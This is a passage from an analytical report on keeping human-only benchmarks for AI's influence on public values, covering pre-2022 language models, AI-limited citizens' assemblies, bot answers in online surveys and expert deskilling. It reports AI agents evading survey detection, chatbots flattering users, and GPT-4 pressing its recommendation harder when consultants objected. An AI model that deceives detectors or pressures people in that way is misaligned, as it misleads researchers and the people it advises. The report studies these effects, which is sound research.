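But participants who talked to talkie were hardly more likely to say they had reconsidered their own values (d = 0.12, a difference that could easily be chance). The topics may be the reason. Few people in 2026 would want to reconsider whether wives may work, and many participants used their free conversation to ask talkie about race, women's rights and homosexuality. One of them did start to wonder "what we believe now that future generations will find shocking", which is the sort of question a reference point should prompt.

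The two models also differed in size, style and ability, and people knew which kind they were talking to, so training on old text may not explain the whole effect. Yakura and colleagues measured the effect only minutes after the conversations. For the guessing game, they picked a single answer per situation in advance, usually one that took talkie's most common position. This kept the game fair, but it hid any disagreement in the record.

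### Whose judgments survive

Both Yakura's and Underwood's teams warn that the written record over-represents people who could write and publish. In TypewriterLM's corpus, for example, books from Harvard's library supply 97.7 per cent of the text. Records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, where servants and labourers gave evidence in something like their own words, supply 0.07 per cent. Developers could give the trial records more weight, but they can't recover the views of people who left no record.

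Testing a model against other old books won't reveal this bias. Underwood and colleagues began their selection with a random sample from the same Harvard collection, though they then searched for overlooked voices, including women, a formerly enslaved man and authors published in Bombay and Tokyo. Opinion polls are a better check because pollsters also question people who never publish. But the Gallup polls that Yakura's team drew on began in 1936, too late to test either talkie or TypewriterLM.

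AI raises new questions, such as whether someone may delete a digital copy of a person. A reader who searches a library from 1930 for an answer will see that it has none. A vintage model may still generate a confident answer, perhaps by analogy with souls or machines. *Chronologic* includes 62 questions that test whether a model declines to answer what nobody could have known at the time. Researchers who want to use a vintage model as a reference point should first run a similar test on their own topic.

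Old texts also contain many values that most people now reject, and talkie's makers warn that it can produce offensive answers. The texts can still serve as a comparison without being treated as an authority. If views in the archive differ from those of an AI-assisted public on whether wives may work, people can explain the change with reasons and events unrelated to AI, such as the experience of women who worked.

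People may use the archive's known faults to dismiss it whenever it contradicts their views. A campaigner could always reply that the same writers were wrong about women. It would help to decide, before consulting the archive, which findings would call for an investigation. The fish-farming country might agree, for example, to look into any argument against a ban that was common before 2022 and has since disappeared from public debate without being refuted.

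### A cutoff in 1930 or in 2022

Talkie's makers set its cutoff at the end of 1930 because US copyright has expired on works published by then. The date is safely pre-AI, but it leaves a gap of more than ninety years in which people changed their minds about empire, race, sex and animals for reasons unrelated to chatbots. If talkie's answers about fish differ from the views of today's public, AI is only one of many possible causes.

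A cutoff in November 2022 would remove most of these other causes. The corpus would include modern research on pain in fish, decades of opinion polls, some early discussion of questions that AI raises, and forums and blogs where people who would never have published a book wrote down what they thought. Much of it began as digital text, so scanning errors would be less of a problem.

Copyright is the main obstacle to training a model with a 2022 cutoff. Wikipedia allows copying under a free licence, but most other writing from 2022 will stay in copyright until the 2090s or later, so a developer would need permission or a legal exception to use it. Leakage would also be harder to measure, because the few years since the cutoff provide less material for test questions. And the model would be less independent of today's systems than talkie, because it would share much of their web training text.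 It could reveal biases that developers have added since 2022, but not those already common online by then.

Using several cutoffs would be more informative than choosing one. If models trained on text up to 2000, 2010 and 2022 showed steadily growing concern for fish, a further rise by 2026 might simply continue the trend. A sudden jump after 2022 would be more suspicious, though a new discovery or a scandal at a fish farm could also cause one. Luo and colleagues mention existing families of models with a cutoff in each year from 2000 to 2024, built mainly for finance. The largest model has 4 billion parameters, less than a third of talkie's size.

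Some older models have a more secure cutoff than any vintage model, because developers published them before ChatGPT existed. For instance, an international group of researchers released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, in July 2022. If someone can show that a copy matches the original files, nothing written after that date can have been in its training data. BLOOM performs poorly by current standards, but researchers could compare the probabilities it gives to different statements about fish with those from a current base model. A large difference would suggest that something in the newer model's data or training had changed the answer, and developers could then look for it.

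## Citizens' assemblies that limit the use of AI

A citizens' assembly can take up new questions and hear the latest evidence, while an archive that ends in 2022 has nothing on questions people first asked in 2026. In the fish-farming country, members could question the scientists who study fish nerves and then say whether the findings justify closing the farms. If the organisers keep AI out of the assembly's work, its conclusion is human-only.

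An assembly usually has 100 to 150 members, meets over several weekends and goes through selection, briefing, discussion, drafting and voting. Researchers have suggested eleven uses for AI in this process. Several would affect what members vote on, though none involves the vote itself.

### Where AI enters

Organisers first invite a large random sample of people, then draw the members from those who volunteer, so that the group resembles the public in age, education and other traits. Ordinary software can make the draw. Organisers are more likely to use language models when they ask the public what the assembly should discuss, because someone has to sort thousands of replies into themes. The sorting matters because an assembly on whether to close fish farms will go differently from one on how to make them less cruel.

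For the briefing, members read background papers and question experts. A language model can simplify the papers, suggest questions, and answer members' questions when no expert is available. Researchers at the University of Wuppertal tested a chatbot for answering questions in a mid-sized German municipality. *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes a chatbot that members could consult at any time, with a database of information from the assembly's own experts. The database limits what the chatbot brings in from outside, but the chatbot's answers can still give one expert's points more prominence than another's. Blank presented the trial in September 2026, and the published abstract describes its design but not its findings.

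During discussion, software can act as a facilitator, rate the quality of the debate as it happens, or play devil's advocate when a group agrees too quickly. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested something close to a devil's advocate in two randomised chatroom experiments. A bot added arguments that nobody had made, and the discussions included a wider range of arguments even when participants knew the bot was AI. This is useful in an ordinary discussion but a problem in one meant to serve as a human-only reference point, because the AI influences which arguments are considered.

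When members draft recommendations, someone has to combine the notes from a dozen tables and write the text. Language models can do both, and people often like the results. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) cites research on the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts group statements and revises them in response to criticism. Across evaluations with more than 5,700 participants, over 56 per cent preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Critics worry that a system built to maximise agreement will hide conflicts between values. *Supporting Citizens’ Assemblies with AI Tools* (Jäske, Kulha and colleagues) describes a pilot of AI-assisted drafting at a 2025 Finnish assembly on energy consumption.

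The two remaining uses are translation, which can come in at every stage, and rewriting the results for different audiences after the vote.

### What to forbid, allow and record

Organisers who want a reference point could start from the principle that AI should not influence which arguments members hear or how they word their conclusions. The table applies this principle to the eleven uses.

| Use of AI | Possible rule | What people do instead |
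|---|---|---|
| Sorting the public's suggestions for the agenda | Forbid | Staff read a random sample and publish their themes |
| Simplifying or summarising briefings | Forbid | An editor writes a plain version, and experts on each side check it |
| Suggesting questions for experts | Forbid | Members write questions in small groups |
| Answering members' questions | Forbid | Researchers reply in writing by the next session |
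| Facilitating | Forbid, except for timers and speaking queues | Trained facilitators run the tables |
| Rating the discussion | Allow after the vote | Observers take notes during sessions |
| Playing devil's advocate | Forbid | Members take turns in the role |
| Combining notes from different tables | Forbid | Note-takers group the points where members can see them |
| Proposing statements for agreement | Forbid | Members write and amend their own |
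| Translating | Allow where no interpreter is available, and record | Interpreters do as much as the budget permits |
| Publicising the results | Allow after the vote, if members approve the text | Members present their own conclusions |

Banning all evidence that AI helped to produce would go too far. If an AI system analysed recordings from fish nerves, assembly members should hear the findings, know where they came from, and have an independent scientist explain how reliable they are. The assembly is meant to check AI's influence on people's values, and members will do that badly if they work from outdated facts.

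Experts may be a bigger source of AI influence than members' phones. A member who consults a chatbot affects one table, but an expert who asks a chatbot for the main arguments about fish farming may pass its framing on to all 150 members. Organisers could require experts to write their own papers and declare any help from AI. They couldn't verify those declarations, but they could have experts answer unscripted questions in person and people on both sides of the issue vet every paper. A good vetting committee should catch some slanted framing whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

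Members can leave their phones in lockers during sessions, but they can still ask a chatbot about the topic at home between weekends. Holding the assembly over a single long weekend would give them fewer chances to do so, but also less time to think. Organisers of longer assemblies could start each weekend by asking members, on an anonymous form, whether they discussed the topic with an AI and what they asked it. Some members would still under-report, though fewer than if organisers threatened to expel people for using AI.

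The assembly should also keep every draft of its recommendations, so that outsiders can see who changed what. If AI helps with drafting, Zaghouani proposes that software also record which contributions each clause seems to come from, then remove a contribution and regenerate the clause to see whether it changes. Members could challenge clauses that misrepresented them, normally up to three per round, and only people could approve the final text.

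None of these rules removes what members absorbed from AI before they arrived, but organisers can measure some of it. They could ask volunteers how much they use AI and select light and heavy users in the same proportions as in the population. They could also record members' views before the briefing and check whether light and heavy users started with different views or changed them differently.

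In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from four countries to discuss how chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) found that participants who had used chatbots and those who hadn't held broadly similar views. Non-users were more cautious, for instance about letting chatbots give offensive answers, but the gaps generally narrowed after discussion. This is mildly reassuring, but the forum took place less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so even the users had not had years of conversations with chatbots.

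### Why online answers may not be human

A survey on an online panel would be much cheaper than an assembly, but researchers can no longer assume that a person wrote each answer. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that takes surveys. It kept a consistent identity, gave answers that fit its earlier ones, and evaded nearly all existing detection methods. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) summarises his 2025 paper in the journal PNAS. In seven national polls before the 2024 US election, 10 to 52 fake answers, at five cents each, would have been enough to change the predicted winner.

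The numbers are that small because the election was close. If a poll of 1,500 people found 60 per cent in favour of closing fish farms, adding 52 fake answers against closure would lower the figure only to 58 per cent. A manipulator would need several hundred to reverse the majority.

Westwood showed what an agent could do, but not how many were taking surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing one survey is much easier than staying undetected on a panel that tracks each account's history and devices. They also object that nobody can check his central claims because he withheld his code. PNAS rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific, which runs such a panel, and another used to advise it.

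*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate so far of how many online survey respondents may be AI. The researchers gave a survey containing 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, to several AI agents and to respondents on seven online platforms. Many real people failed some of the tests, so the researchers kept only the five that best separated people from agents, and counted anyone who failed at least one of these as possible AI. Only 2.4 per cent of the people tested in person failed. The figure was 6 per cent on Prolific, which was not significantly different, but 19.6 per cent on Qualtrics's panel and 41 per cent on a service that uses Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

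These answers changed the result when Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among the people tested in person. After the researchers removed the suspect answers, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 and the two groups no longer differed significantly.

One agent, whose designer knew all the tests, was never caught. Zhang and colleagues don't expect many like it, because completing a survey this way cost $6.23 and paid $1. That should deter people who take surveys for money, but a campaign to influence opinion on fish farming could buy 500 such responses for about $3,100, though it would also need 500 accounts that could pass the platform's identity checks.

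A real person may also paste in a chatbot's answer, which these tests can miss. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45 per cent of participants in a pilot on Prolific copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, though not all of them necessarily used AI. Checking respondents against official records may not help either. When Pew Research Center tested matching people to a list of registered voters for *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026), the poll became less accurate because the method excluded genuine respondents.

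Meeting in person ensures that the participants are people rather than AI agents, and it lets organisers hand out the final questionnaire on paper in a room without phones. A video meeting is only a partial safeguard, because a member can appear on camera while reading from a chatbot in another window.

### DeliberationBench

Researchers have already used human deliberation to judge AI's influence, though with deliberative polls rather than assemblies. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after balanced briefing and moderated discussion. Participants don't have to agree on recommendations. They each fill in confidential questionnaires, so organisers can see how individual views changed and participants aren't pressured to go along with the group.

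In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) used four such polls from the US as their standard. They took 65 proposals from the polls, such as paying every adult $1,000 a month or ending emissions from coal by 2035. They recruited 4,088 Americans on Prolific and asked for their views on a few related proposals. Three quarters discussed those proposals with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The rest talked to a model about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average. Afterwards, everyone gave their views again.

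For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after the AI conversations with the average change in the original poll. For example, if deliberation had made people more supportive of nuclear power and less supportive of cash payments, they checked whether talking to chatbots did the same. The changes tended to match, both on general political issues (p = 0.02) and on rules for chatbots (p = 0.01), so chance is an unlikely explanation. There was no sign of a match among people who had talked about travel.

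A match in direction is good news about the models, but a chatbot could move people the same way as deliberation and still move them too far or use worse arguments. The models might also have learned from the polls' briefing papers and press coverage, which would make the two sources less independent than they look. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a similar result doesn't imply a similar process. They also point out that a chatbot might sometimes influence people better than a poll would, so they don't want developers to train models to match the polls.

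Participants' views were closer together after the original polls, with the standard deviation falling by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the AI conversations, however, it rose by about 0.1 points. This rise was statistically significant on its own but not when compared with the group that talked about travel (p = 0.07), so the chatbots may not have pushed people apart. The contrast is clearer in the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican, which shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed after the AI conversations.

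Hewitt and colleagues suspect that chatbots tell people what they want to hear, while strangers around a table don't. They did not test this, but their suspicion fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that chatbots gave way in debates more than people did.

The six models also had very similar effects, even though participants rated GPT-5 as less accurate and less enjoyable than the others. As in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, comparing the models only with one another would not have revealed the effects they shared.

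### How independent the four polls were

Only one of the four polls took place both before ChatGPT's release and without an automated moderator.

| Poll | Date | US participants | Setting | Proposals used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room | September 2019 | 523 | In person, human moderators | 9 |
| Climate and Energy | September 2021 | 962 | Online, automated moderator | 12 |
| Democratic Reform | June 2023 | 582 | Online, AI-assisted moderator | 8 |
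| Meta Community Forum | October 2023 | 393 | Online, automated moderator | 34 |

The proposals in the benchmark's breakdown add up to 63, not 65. The benchmark also dates the Democratic Reform poll to 2022, but Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Poll on Democratic Reform* (2023) and NORC's *America in One Room* both place it in 2023, after ChatGPT's release.

The 2019 poll is the cleanest example. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes how voters from around the country met in Dallas from Thursday afternoon to Sunday lunchtime, stayed in the same groups of about 13, and put questions to experts who disagreed with one another. *America in One Room*, by Helena, the organisation that set up the event, reports that a follow-up a year later still found an effect. None of the chatbot experiments described earlier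 followed people for nearly that long.

The automated moderator in the later polls was a modest form of AI mediation. On Stanford's platform, it managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet people to talk, intervened when someone was rude and moved groups through the agenda. An organiser who strictly limits AI might accept these functions. But the moderator also guided groups as they wrote questions for the experts, which comes closer to influencing what people discuss.

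The Meta Community Forum supplies more than half of the proposals, but it is the weakest reference point because it was about chatbots and its sponsor makes them. The share of US participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5 per cent before the event to 71.3 per cent afterwards. Chang and colleagues attribute the rise to the deliberations, so some participants had presumably tried a chatbot during the process. That doesn't invalidate the participants' conclusions, but a benchmark for AI's influence would be more convincing if most of it came from events like the one in Dallas.

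### How big a difference 150 people can reveal

Even a perfectly independent assembly can detect only fairly large differences. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose 150 members of an assembly rate a ban on fish farming from 0 to 10, their ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and the organisers already know the public's average. The standard error, which is roughly how far the average of a random group tends to fall from the true average, is:

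2.5 / √150 ≈ 0.20

Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none. To meet both standards, the difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or roughly 0.6 points. On a yes-or-no question where 60 per cent of the public favours a ban, the assembly's figure would have to differ from the public's by about 11 percentage points.

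The smallest difference that could be reliably detected is probably larger, because people at the same table influence one another. With about twelve people per table, it would rise to about 0.7 points if differences between tables accounted for 5 per cent of the variation in ratings.

An assembly could detect shifts as large as those Lyu and colleagues found two weeks after people talked to a chatbot with a moral theory, which would be between 1.3 and 1.8 points on this scale. But if AI had shifted the public's views by a quarter of a point, a single assembly would have less than a one in four chance of detecting it. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 points would take about 1,200 members, or eight assemblies. If one assembly agrees with the public, that therefore rules out a large influence from AI but not a small one.

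### Separating deliberation from the absence of AI

If an assembly differs from the public, AI may not be the reason. Suppose the public's average support for a ban is 6.5 and an AI-free assembly ends at 5.5. Chatbots may have pushed the public towards a ban, or the members may have changed their minds because they met fish farmers for the first time and spent four weekends on a subject that most people think about only briefly.

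To separate the effects of deliberation and AI, organisers would have to run a second assembly that used AI, with the same experts and schedule, and randomly assign volunteers to one or the other. If both ended at 5.5, deliberation would be the likely cause. If the second stayed at 6.5, the difference would likely be due to AI. Comparing two further groups, one that only read the briefing and one that read it and then talked to a chatbot, would show how AI affects people who don't deliberate. This design would be expensive, and with 150 people in each assembly, it could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about 0.8 points.

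*DeliberationBench* can't separate the two explanations, because its polls differed from its chatbot conversations in almost every way. Poll participants talked to people instead of a chatbot, but they also had access to experts, more time, and people in their group who disagreed with them. Fishkin and colleagues report that in earlier deliberative polls, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all, so discussion itself probably causes much of the change. Views also converged in the climate poll, which had an automated moderator, so that kind of AI evidently doesn't prevent convergence.

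Researchers in Finland have begun to separate the effect of an automated moderator from the effect of meeting online. In *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues randomly assigned 671 people to meet in person with human moderators, online with human moderators, or online with an automated moderator. They predicted that opinions and knowledge would change in the same way in all three groups.

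The most relevant trial took place at the University of Turku in spring 2026. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a design with four conditions. Groups had AI help when learning about the topic, when combining their viewpoints, at both stages, or at neither. Surveys before and after measured knowledge, attitudes and trust.

470 students met online in 86 small groups for about two hours and wrote 258 recommendations on the use of AI in their studies. They asked for clear guidelines and training, but also for some coursework that doesn't rely on AI. Kulha, Leino and colleagues published these recommendations in June 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies* and left the results on AI's effects for later.

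Those results should show whether AI changes what a group concludes, at least among students who discuss AI for two hours. They won't show the effect of deliberation itself, because all four conditions included it. The sample is also less random than planned. Because so many volunteers had dropped out of earlier events, the organisers invited every Finnish speaker who signed up by the first deadline and drew lots only among the other volunteers.

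### Costs, translation and access

Zhang and colleagues paid people a dollar each for a survey that took about eight minutes. Citizens' assemblies cost far more per person. Britain's 2020 climate assembly had 108 members and a budget of about £520,000, or nearly £5,000 a member. France's climate convention had 150 members and cost about €5.4 million, or about €36,000 a member.

Some of the money goes toward getting a representative group to attend. For the 2019 gathering in Dallas, according to Democracy Journal, staff helped participants get leave from work and find child care. Without such help, people with little spare time drop out. The Democratic Reform poll met online, but the magazine's reporter, who followed one of its groups, noticed that it was older and whiter than the country.

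Blank writes that organisers are interested in AI mainly because it could lower these costs. An assembly that limits AI therefore gives up some of the savings. The extra cost is modest for one assembly. Twelve human note-takers for eight days, at an assumed €250 a day each, would cost €24,000. The extra cost becomes prohibitive at large scale. One process on Stanford's platform had 2,069 small groups, and without the automated moderator it would have needed more than 500 human moderators working in 19 languages.

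AI translation is the hardest use to give up. Two interpreters for eight days would cost about €11,000 per language, assuming €700 a day each, and they could serve only one table at a time. The organisers would have to either seat all the speakers of a language together, which defeats the purpose of mixing people, or pay for several pairs. When interpreters at the Global Assembly on the climate translated after each speaker, members had less time to talk, and some missed nuances in what others said.

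AI translation is quicker and cheaper but works less well for languages with little written material online. Interpreters can also explain context that a literal translation misses, such as why a member from a fishing village takes offence at a word. An assembly could reserve its interpreters for live discussion in those languages and use AI for documents, with a bilingual person checking each one.

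A complete ban on AI would also remove automatic live captions for deaf members, software that reads documents aloud to blind members, and quick plain-language versions for people who read with difficulty. Human captioners, readers and editors can replace these, but if the organisers don't budget for them, the assembly will lose some of the people whose views are already hardest to find in an archive.

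It is probably safest to allow aids such as AI translation and captions for anyone who needs them, and to record who uses them. If 10 of the 150 members relied on these aids, the organisers could publish the result with and without their votes. A conclusion that held either way would depend little on those votes, although the ten members would also have influenced the other 140 by speaking in the discussions.

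## Human experts who can judge without AI

A citizens' assembly can consider arguments that are too new for any archive, but its members have only a few weekends to learn the subject and mostly rely on others to tell them which research is sound. Suppose an AI system in the fish-farming country produces a new argument for the ban: trout with injured lips start eating again sooner if they get a painkiller, so they must suffer as people do. A fish physiologist might know that the drug also makes healthy trout hungrier, which would explain the result even if the trout felt no pain. An ethicist might notice that even if trout do feel pain, it doesn't follow that their suffering is like a person's. Each expert has identified a specific step that fails, and other people can check that step for themselves.

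Experts can serve as a reference point only if they can do this work without AI. A vet who examined fish by eye for twenty years and then read AI reports for five may have lost some of that skill by relying on the tool, which is called deskilling. A vet who qualified last year may never have learned to examine fish unaided. A vet who is still skilled may nevertheless approve whatever the AI recommends. Practice might restore lost skill, but it won't stop a skilled vet from deferring to the AI.

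### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI to spot bowel growths in late 2021. The software was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before it arrived with 648 that the same 19 doctors performed without it in the three months after.

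Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards they did so in 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. These doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to prompts become less focused without them.

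Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the extra work could have left doctors tired or short of time. He also doubted that anyone with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead.

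Another of the study's figures supports the critics. In the three months after AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the patients they examined with the software on, which is also lower than before. If reliance on AI fully explained the decline, detection probably would not have fallen when the doctors were using it. The patients or the pace of work may have changed too, though this smaller gap could be due to chance.

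Later studies are more reassuring. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025). *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, reports that unaided detection did not decline and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. But the research team included developers of the AI system, and the doctors may have improved over three years for other reasons.

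Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of patients before using AI and 27.2 per cent after it was gone. The measured fall is small, but the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23 per cent, which would be nearly as large as the one in the Polish study.

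Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors who no longer had AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Perhaps AI weakens attention while people work with it, and the effect wears off. If so, a few unaided days each week may not be enough to keep experts sharp. The Polish doctors performed nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after it arrived, and their detection rate still fell. Longer periods away from AI might work better, although nobody has compared them with a few unaided days each week.

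### Skills that people never learn

Doctors who have grown rusty once had the skill, but less experienced doctors may not acquire it by working with AI. The seven less experienced doctors in Pedersen's study found polyps in 31.9 per cent of patients before AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent after it was removed. After adjustment for differences between the doctors, the odds of finding a polyp without the AI were almost the same at the end as at the start. The doctors did better with the AI, but it isn't clear that they learned anything from it. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study could easily have missed a modest lasting gain.

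The evidence from schools is clearer. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey maths problems to practise on, some with help from GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam that everyone took unaided. A version that gave hints prepared with teachers, instead of answers, largely avoided the harm. The experiment covered one subject and a few lessons, so it can't show what happens to someone who trains with AI for ten years.

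Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, two doctors who wrote to the journal about the Polish study, worry that trainees will learn to look for the software's markings instead of polyps. They recommend regular training sessions with the AI off. For a long-lived reserve of experts, trainees failing to learn the skill matters more than experts getting rusty, because rusty experts can still teach. Once the last people who learned a skill without AI have retired, their successors will have to reconstruct it from books.

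### Experts who defer

Skilled people can also defer to an AI over their own judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Experience offered only partial protection. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 79.7 and 19.8 per cent for inexperienced ones. Part of each gap may reflect help from the correct suggestions, and a real system would make far fewer mistakes.

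Teaching people about AI's faults is also not enough. In a trial with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, those who received flawed advice from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may still have helped somewhat. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by about the same amount whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. Experts who want to give an independent opinion should therefore write it down before they see advice from an AI or another person.

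Arguing with the AI can make matters worse by prompting it to argue harder. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers analysed all 4,339 prompts and the tactics in the model's replies. When consultants questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 produced more statistics to support it. If they pressed further, it apologised and flattered them but kept its conclusion. If they still objected, it used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport.

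The critic Stephen Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer, in which case it was reasonable for the model to defend its choice. Newer models may also behave differently. In Jiang and colleagues' debates, chatbots gave way more than people did. The study is also better evidence of what GPT-4 wrote than of how often it changed consultants' minds. But the researchers' main advice, to check an answer outside the chat, applies whether a model tends to defend its answers or give way. They also suggest using other language models as critics, which may catch many errors but would not be a human-only check.

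### The shortage of people working without AI

It may become hard to recruit experts to work without AI well before any of them lose their skills. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, ran into this problem while studying how much AI speeds up programmers. In an experiment that began in August 2025, it paid 57 experienced developers $50 an hour to work on their own projects. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR chose at random which ones they could use AI for.

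Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working the old way to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

METR thinks the problem affected a minority of developers and tasks. Pay had also fallen from $150 an hour in an earlier experiment, which probably put some people off. But METR expects the reluctance to grow as AI improves. The people who refused were probably those who expected the most from AI. A reserve of ethicists who volunteer to work without AI could have the same bias. If most of them joined because they distrust AI, their disagreement with it would be less informative.

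### From polyps to moral judgment

No one seems to have studied ethicists or judges the way researchers studied Polish endoscopists. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno write that there is almost no research on how repeatedly delegating to language models affects people's capacity to deliberate for themselves. For now, anyone asking whether AI weakens moral judgment has to extrapolate from studies of other skills.

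Moral judgment may hold up better than polyp detection because people also practise it outside work. An ethicist who drafts every report with AI still has to decide whether to forgive a friend. Moral judgment may also depend less on continuous attention, which could be what lapsed in Poland. But few people get everyday practice at the specialised part of the job, such as finding the hidden premise in a forty-page argument about fish farming, and ethicists are most likely to leave that part to AI.

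A bigger difference is that endoscopists get feedback that ethicists don't. A laboratory can tell an endoscopist whether a growth was an adenoma, and a clinic can count how many each doctor finds. Nobody can count the moral errors an ethicist missed, so ethicists' judgment could decline for years without anyone noticing. It is also unclear how reliable their judgment is to begin with. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their verdicts about as much as it affected other people's. Training may improve the ability to analyze arguments more than it improves the reliability of verdicts.

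Examiners could test experts' ability to judge moral arguments without AI by planting flaws for them to find, such as a misreported study, a word that changes its meaning halfway through, or a principle applied to dogs but not to pigs. If the same experts found 70 per cent of the flaws one year and 50 per cent three years later, in tests of similar difficulty, the examiners would have evidence of deskilling without having to agree on what is right. The test would miss other moral skills, such as noticing that a discussion of animal welfare leaves out fish.

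### Manual flying and celestial navigation

For decades, airlines have had to maintain pilots' manual flying skills alongside autopilots that fly better. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control of an aircraft that could still fly. All 228 people on board died. In 2013, the US aviation regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Since 2019, it has required airline pilots to practise some emergencies by hand in a simulator, including flight with unreliable speed readings.

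Research on pilots also suggests which skills need the most practice. Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The sample is small, but moral judgment is much more like keeping track of a position than handling the controls, so it may also need regular practice.

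The US Naval Academy stopped teaching midshipmen to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made the skill obsolete. It started again in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam or falsify the satellite signals. Merchant officers had kept learning celestial navigation because international rules required it, so teachers and up-to-date textbooks were still available. A country that let its ethicists lose the ability to judge without AI could recover it in the same way only if some other institution had preserved it.

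Celestial navigation also shows how a crude instrument can check a precise one. A good navigator with a sextant can fix a ship's position to within a mile or two, while a satellite receiver is accurate to within metres. The sextant would still expose a false satellite signal that misplaced the ship by fifty miles, but not one that misplaced it by two hundred metres. Unaided experts might likewise catch an AI's large moral errors and miss its small ones. But navigators know roughly how inaccurate a sextant is because they can compare its readings with the known position of a harbour, whereas ethicists have no equivalent reference point for measuring the error in their own judgments.

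### What a reserve would need and what it would cost

The pilots' arrangements work because everyone who wants to keep flying has to practise, the employer pays for the time, and an examiner checks the result. A profession could ask the same of its members and choose by lot who joins the reserve each year. Choosing by lot would also reduce the bias from relying on volunteers.

Members would have to learn their field before using AI, and keep practising without it. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals schedule periods with the AI off and separately audit doctors' performance with and without it. They don't consider all loss of skill harmful, because doctors can give more attention to other tasks when AI takes one over. They think it becomes unsafe when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need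 if the AI is unavailable or wrong.

Practice costs less than it might seem, at least for the expert's employer. If someone spends a share *h* of their time without AI, and AI makes them *k* times as productive, the fraction of output they lose compared with using AI all the time is:

*h* × (1 − 1/*k*)

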